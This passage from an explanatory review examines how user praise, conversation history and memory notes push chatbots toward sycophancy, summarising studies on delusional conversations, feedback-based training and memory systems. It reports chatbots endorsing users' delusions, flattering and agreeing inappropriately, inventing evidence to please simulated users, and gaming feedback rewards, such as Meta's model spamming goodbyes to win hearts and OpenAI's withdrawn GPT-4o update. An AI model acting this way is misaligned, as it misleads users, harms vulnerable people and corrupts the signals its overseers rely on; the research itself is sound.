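A chatbot could continue a claim after the user drops it. Suppose, for example, that the user endorses a delusion in one message and then writes only neutral messages. With the model's average values, the chances that the chatbot endorses a delusion are as follows.

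| Reply | What has happened so far | Chance that this reply endorses a delusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | No delusional messages yet | 7% |
| First | The user has just endorsed a delusion | 21% |
| Second | The first reply did not endorse a delusion | 9% |
| Second | The first reply did | 21% |
| Third | The first two replies both did | 30% |

The user's influence has almost gone by the chatbot's second reply if the first didn't endorse the delusion, but if the first did, that reply keeps the chance of another endorsement high. We would expect this pattern if a user introduces a claim and the chatbot then keeps repeating it. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the initial push. The result also fits the experiments in which models stuck to answers they could see.

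If the port conversation worked the same way, one compliment about the silting theory would mainly affect the next reply. If that reply mentioned silting, later replies would be more likely to mention it too. But the model proposed the theory itself, so its own words would have started influencing its replies before the user approved of anything.

The chatbots also seemed to influence the users. The researchers' statistical model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three parameters, where about 8 would have been significant). This counts against the simplest version of the idea that chatbots only echo beliefs users would have expressed anyway, though it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused those beliefs.

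### Other explanations for the chatbot's persistence

Earlier messages can help predict later ones without causing them. The researchers describe their evidence as temporal dependence and acknowledge that something they didn't measure could explain it. They could not ethically test for causation by provoking delusions in people.

One possible cause of the apparent self-influence is the subject of the conversation. The statistical model includes a separate starting level for each participant but not for each conversation. Suppose someone uses one conversation to develop a theory of a conscious AI and another to plan dinner. Delusional replies will cluster in the first, and the model's estimate of self-influence may include that clustering even if the chatbot is only following the user's subject.

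The labels could also add to the clustering. The labelling model read each message along with the three before it, so a neutral message that followed several delusional ones may have been more likely to be labelled delusional. Random labelling errors, by contrast, would tend to hide real influences. By the majority judgement of three people, about a third of the user messages and a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled delusional were false alarms. People often disagreed with each other about these messages too.

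The sample limits how far the results apply. All 19 people had experienced relatively severe delusions and chose to share their logs. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. Newer models may repeat their own claims less or recover from them better.

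The label also measures endorsement of a delusion, which is different from praise. A user can endorse a delusion without complimenting an answer ("I believe you are conscious"), compliment an answer without endorsing any claim ("You explain things so well"), or do both ("Your theory is convincing"). The results are therefore most relevant to praise that endorses a claim, and they can't show whether a message's warmth matters.

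Researchers could use these logs for a controlled test without involving vulnerable users. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations to evaluate chatbots. Researchers could replay a conversation up to a user's compliment, then replace the compliment with a neutral message or remove the delusion from the chatbot's earlier reply, and see how the next reply changes.

### Praise and flattery in ordinary conversations

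Ordinary users rarely gave excessive praise in Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026). The researchers had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four versions of Llama models about values, controversial subjects, emotional wellbeing or anything they liked. GPT-5.4 then scored the messages from 1 to 10 for several traits, including user sycophancy, defined as "excessive agreement with and praise of the assistant's responses". This is the closest measure of praise in any of these studies. Users averaged 1.18, and 90% of conversations got the minimum score.

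To see how users and models affected each other, the researchers scored each message in conversations with at least three user turns. They limited this analysis to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on people's preferences. Leaving out a small adjustment for the version of the model, the result for sycophancy was:

score of the reply = constant + 0.15 × score of the user's message + 0.39 × score of the model's previous reply

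A user message that scored one point higher predicted a reply that scored 0.15 points higher. The model's previous reply was a stronger predictor, point for point. Because the model's replies also influence its later ones, about 0.06 of that 0.15-point increase would remain in the next reply and 0.02 in the one after. The model also affected the user slightly, since a one-point rise in its score predicted a 0.06-point rise in the score of the user's next message.

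Kirk and colleagues describe this as mutually reinforcing sycophancy. The effects are statistically significant but too small to produce a rapid spiral by themselves. They also fade quickly, although they can't be compared directly with the influences in the delusional conversations because the scales differ.

The score doesn't separate praise from agreement, and sincere thanks for a useful answer would probably get the minimum because they aren't excessive. The outcome measured is also sycophancy towards the user, which is different from confidence in an earlier answer. A similar analysis of relationship-seeking, such as treating the other speaker as a friend, found almost the same pattern, with values of 0.14 for the user's message and 0.46 for the model's previous reply.

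The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile. The simulated users were much more sycophantic than the real ones, with an average score of 3.41, and their sycophancy had the opposite effect on the models. When a simulated user's score rose by one point, the reply's score fell by 0.08. This is a serious problem for tests such as Spiral-Bench, where a model also plays the user, although a different simulated user might behave more naturally.

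### Two weeks of conversation history

A long conversation history can also change a model's answer to an unrelated question. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would normally use a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, all in one continuous conversation.

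The researchers then gave five models ten new requests for personal advice, with and without each student's history. They based the requests on Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority verdict of three people in 81.5% of a sample.

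In a third condition, the models received a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from the conversations. Some chat products carry similar summaries into later conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with the full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
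| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile with a few facts about the user had a much larger effect than the full conversations. The prompt for the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information itself. The GPT-5.1 results show that a long history doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

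The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The researchers' equation allows the effect of history to differ by gender and politics. As written, its main estimate applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberal, and only 8 of the 38 fit that description. The differences between groups weren't significant, but real differences could easily go undetected in such a small study. Llama also produced nonsense when given some histories, and the researchers excluded 38% of the students' conversations from its results.

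The researchers didn't separate users who praised the chatbot from those who didn't. When they replaced the students' histories with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. A model that becomes more agreeable after a long, friendly conversation may therefore be responding to its length.

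The researchers also tested whether two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, adjusted their explanations of political issues to match the user's views. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. Conversation history alone made no significant difference in either model. The ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's views from the conversation, and they rose by about a quarter to half a point when its guess was very accurate.

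This is some evidence that a model can infer what a user would like to hear, which is one way praise might affect its later answers. A user who often calls economic explanations convincing reveals something about their views, and the model could use that information later. But a user could also reveal those views by asking questions, without praising any answers.

### A feedback loop in theory

Before these logs became available, theorists had proposed that users and chatbots could reinforce each other's false beliefs. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány and colleagues, takes its title from a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In its theory, as Mehta and colleagues describe it, a vulnerable user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats.

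The loop doesn't require the user to reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user is trying to decide whether a statement is true or false, and starts at 50%. In each simulated round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing "true" or "false" with probabilities that match their current belief.
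2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever would best support the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make the evidence up.
4. The user updates their belief as if the report were impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the opinion it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. One supporting report raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to about 69%. The user then becomes more likely to state that opinion again, which leads the sycophantic chatbot to support it again. After 12 more supporting reports than opposing ones, the user is more than 99% sure.

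The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with a fully impartial chatbot, but happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled users significantly more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage than one that made it up to please the user.

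Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

These results show that a feedback loop is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens. To judge what level of sycophancy is realistic, Chandra and colleagues cite the SycEval benchmark, which found that current models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. That benchmark tested how models respond when a user challenges them, so the rate could be very different in ordinary conversations. The simulated user also gets information only from the chatbot, while a real user can ask a friend or look something up.

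In the logs, delusional messages from chatbots predicted later delusional messages from users, which supports one part of the theory. The labels record only what people wrote, so they can't show how the users' private confidence changed. The simulation also seems to leave out something important, because its chatbot has no tendency to repeat itself and chooses each report using only the new evidence and what the user currently believes. In the real conversations, the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones was the largest of the four influences.

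Praise would matter in the simulation only because it reveals what the user believes. If the user told the sycophantic chatbot that its silting theory was convincing, its next report would favour silting, as it would if the user wrote, without any warmth, "I think it was the silting."

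## What becomes of praise after the conversation

A compliment normally stops affecting a model when the conversation ends. Its effect can last longer if the developer uses it as a reward to change the model's weights, or if software stores a note about it and adds that note to later conversations.

### From a compliment to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and mark it with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they used these hearts to train the model behind it:

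1. They labelled each reply 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not, and collected a million examples. Each included up to ten turns of the conversation before the reply.
2. They trained a reward model, a second model that estimates the probability p that a reply will get a heart.
3. The chat model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored them.
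4. Training changed the chat model's weights to make the best-scoring replies more likely. Other reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety, using different prompts.

In the second step, training reduced the error

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. The loss is small when p is close to 1 for replies with hearts and close to 0 for the rest. A reply without a heart therefore counts as a 0, even if the user was perfectly satisfied with it.

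A message such as "thanks, that's great" needs an extra step, because software has to interpret the words. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They discarded unclear reactions and numbered the others from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the probability that the label y is above each of the lower levels and adds these up:

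score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

When a user reacted positively to one answer, their method also counted an unclear reaction as positive if it came within two turns and concerned a similar request. This added about 12,300 positive labels, but the researchers checked the idea on only 20 examples, 90% of which supported it. Praise for the silting explanation could therefore also count in favour of a doubtful answer about the second port.

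Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels. For each piece of text in an earlier answer, they calculate how much the user's next message changes its probability:

A = log π(piece | conversation, next message) − log π(piece | conversation)

Training makes pieces with a positive A more likely and pieces with a negative A less likely, so it would turn a temporary effect of praise into a lasting one. If reading "that was convincing" makes the model more likely to write about silting, training would make it more likely to do so without the compliment. If the compliment has no effect in the context, the model learns nothing from it. The researchers show some examples with positive reactions but don't measure the effect of praise separately.

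### What hearts taught Meta's model

Han and colleagues compared three versions of the model that differed only in how heavily training weighted predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
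| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so a 28% increase meant a rise from about 1.00 to 1.28 per thousand replies. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it kept saying goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because users often gave one as they left. The reward model could not distinguish goodbyes that prompted a heart from those that merely coincided with one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

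The replies became more cheerful but not noticeably longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy or sycophancy, so their results don't show that the model became more willing to confirm false claims. A compliment about one port would also be one example among a million, so training on such data is more likely to change how a model writes than to teach it that a particular harbour silted up.

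### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

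OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't report a test of the update with only the ratings removed, so how much they contributed is unknown. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

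The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. If people reward flattery during training, measuring whether users like the result is unlikely to reveal the problem.

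### How often users praise, and whether the answer deserves it

Explicit praise is rare in real chats. When Peng and colleagues had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, 1% were positive, 17% were negative and 82% were neutral, mostly new requests. Hearts were even rarer. Users of Meta's chatbot gave them to about 0.1% of replies, so researchers increased the share of replies with hearts in the training examples to 10%. A few expressive users can therefore have a large influence on the trained model.

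Neither figure measures how often the praised answer was right. The best numbers on that come from a customer-service test in *Learning through Discernment*, a November 2026 study of small models trained on people's reactions. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who couldn't see the company's database. One asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task.

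Before any training, a separate model read the customers' final messages and found clear approval in 34 of 292 conversations. The agent had failed in 20 of those 34. Applying Bayes' rule to the reported rates, we find that approval was more informative for some kinds of task than for others.

| Type of task | Approval after a success | Approval after a failure | Warranted confidence after approval, starting from 70% |
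| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 95% |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | 32% |

Approval was strong evidence of success in the retail tasks but evidence of failure in the airline tasks. This may be partly because the right response to some airline requests was to refuse, and customers seldom praise a refusal. The numbers are small and the customers were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for real people. But approval would still be an unreliable sign of success whenever users can't check the answer.

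### Learning from thanks

The same study tested what happens when a model trains on such reactions. In one series of experiments, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated customers in an online store. Each day it attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge went by the true outcome, the model's score on separate shopping tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week.

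Politeness became a serious problem when the judge was a model that read the customers' reactions. After the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, one customer wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned from one, two or three such failures on the first night. It then mostly stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3.

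A stricter judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but *Learning through Discernment* doesn't establish whether that caused the decline.

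In the customer-service test, careful reading was not enough to tell whether the agent had succeeded, because the customers didn't know. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%, so approval was not the only cause of the decline. The effect of approval was clearest in the airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on approval.

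The models were very small, and much of what they learned in the shop was to finish a purchase. A large company would also mix user feedback with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did. The experiments show that politeness can easily distort automatic training, but not how much it would harm a commercial chatbot.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

If people reward agreement regardless of the facts, training a model on their approval will make it sycophantic, even when software classifies every reaction correctly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such a preference in three datasets of people's choices between answers, using another model to rate how much each answer agreed with the user.

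| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for more agreeable answers was modest, and much of it was reasonable. In all three collections, people tended to choose the more agreeable answer when the user had made a valid factual claim. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend heavily on who chooses and what the researchers ask them to judge.

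This weakens the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. But a model trained on many examples of justified agreement could still learn to agree too often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these collections to test this.

The researchers did test a related cause. Developers often have a language model judge answers against written criteria instead of asking people. Claude's criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views. For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised the value, and again with criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first case and 36.9% in the second. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed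 effects. Still, the result shows that a model can learn excessive agreement even when the judge is not a person who might want praise.

People's ratings of whole conversations show a clearer conflict between accuracy and approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the resulting versions. In a separate test with persistent users, the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version.

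People liked the accurate version least. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that training a model on satisfaction ratings would make it correct people less bluntly, but wouldn't necessarily make it flatter them more. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it corrected them rather than the corrections. In a second experiment, 198 people got help with their emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions of the model.

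Naveed and Fain also tested how a user's approval of a text affects a model's judgement of it. When a user said they really liked an argument, mathematical solution or poem, the ordinary model's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2% for the version told to prioritise accuracy. The text wasn't the model's own answer, and the user said they liked it while asking for feedback. Still, these results are some of the most direct evidence that approval can change a model's assessment and that an instruction can weaken the effect.

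### What better filtering can achieve

User feedback can improve a model when developers select it carefully. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. For comparison, they used the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
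| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the researchers used selected conversations, the gains were small but appeared in every test. They warn that users might reward misleading answers, and that their method doesn't distinguish good feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

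A small amount of filtering can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 of about 186,000 labels, all cases in which a user had complained about a proper refusal. The corrections raised their smaller reward model's accuracy in recognising proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy in recognising good answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

The larger version of their reward model scored 69.7% on a test that included misleading stylistic cues, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On another standard test, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Reactions from real chats can therefore teach a model to favor accuracy over style in some cases, but training on them doesn't give better results on every test.

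Most of this success comes from criticism, which tells a model what to change. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports that a large model fixed 89% of problems when given real users' complaints and corrections, up from 70% without them. A small model improved from 26% to 53%. A model acting as judge often missed the improvement. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Poor judging may therefore have made user feedback look less useful than it is.

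In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into requirements that any valid answer must meet, optional refinements, and parts that should teach the model nothing. Under their rules, general praise such as "That's great" would probably teach the model nothing. Praise for a specific feature, such as "the dates helped", might count as an optional refinement, which their system would apply only where it fits.

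### Approval stored in memory

Praise can also carry over into later conversations without training, through the notes some assistants keep about a user. If a user praises the silting explanation, the software might store "User thinks the harbour silted up." The model's guess would then appear in later conversations as the user's belief, without the original doubts. No published test appears to have stored a compliment in such notes, but several have stored users' mistaken beliefs.

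*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. The models saw either the full conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The table shows how often models that had answered a moral question correctly without any history switched to the answer that suited the user's view.

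| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The effect was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate was 4.9% with the full conversation and at most 7.8% with a memory system. The same mechanism helped when the user's stored belief was right, with memory systems leading models to correct 38% to 43% of their errors on these questions.

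Mem0 and MemOS kept mainly what the user had said and often lost the assistant's objections, which may explain why they had the largest effects. Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had criticised the misconception (42.1%) or supported it (43.7%). For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3% when Mem0 also kept the assistant's messages, and to 12.8% when a summary of the whole conversation replaced the notes. The full conversation caused more sycophancy when the prompt presented it as stored memories (21.4%) than when the prompt was minimal (12.6%).

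Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect with written user profiles. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. A note about an old compliment might therefore matter most when the software places it next to a related request.

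These tests are deliberately difficult and use simulated users, so they may exaggerate the effect of memory in ordinary use. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The user's final statement may matter more than the assistant's objections. Bensal and colleagues report that Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when simulated users admitted their mistake after the assistant criticised it. If stored praise works the same way, a user who discovers that the harbour never silted up could limit the damage by saying so before the conversation ends.
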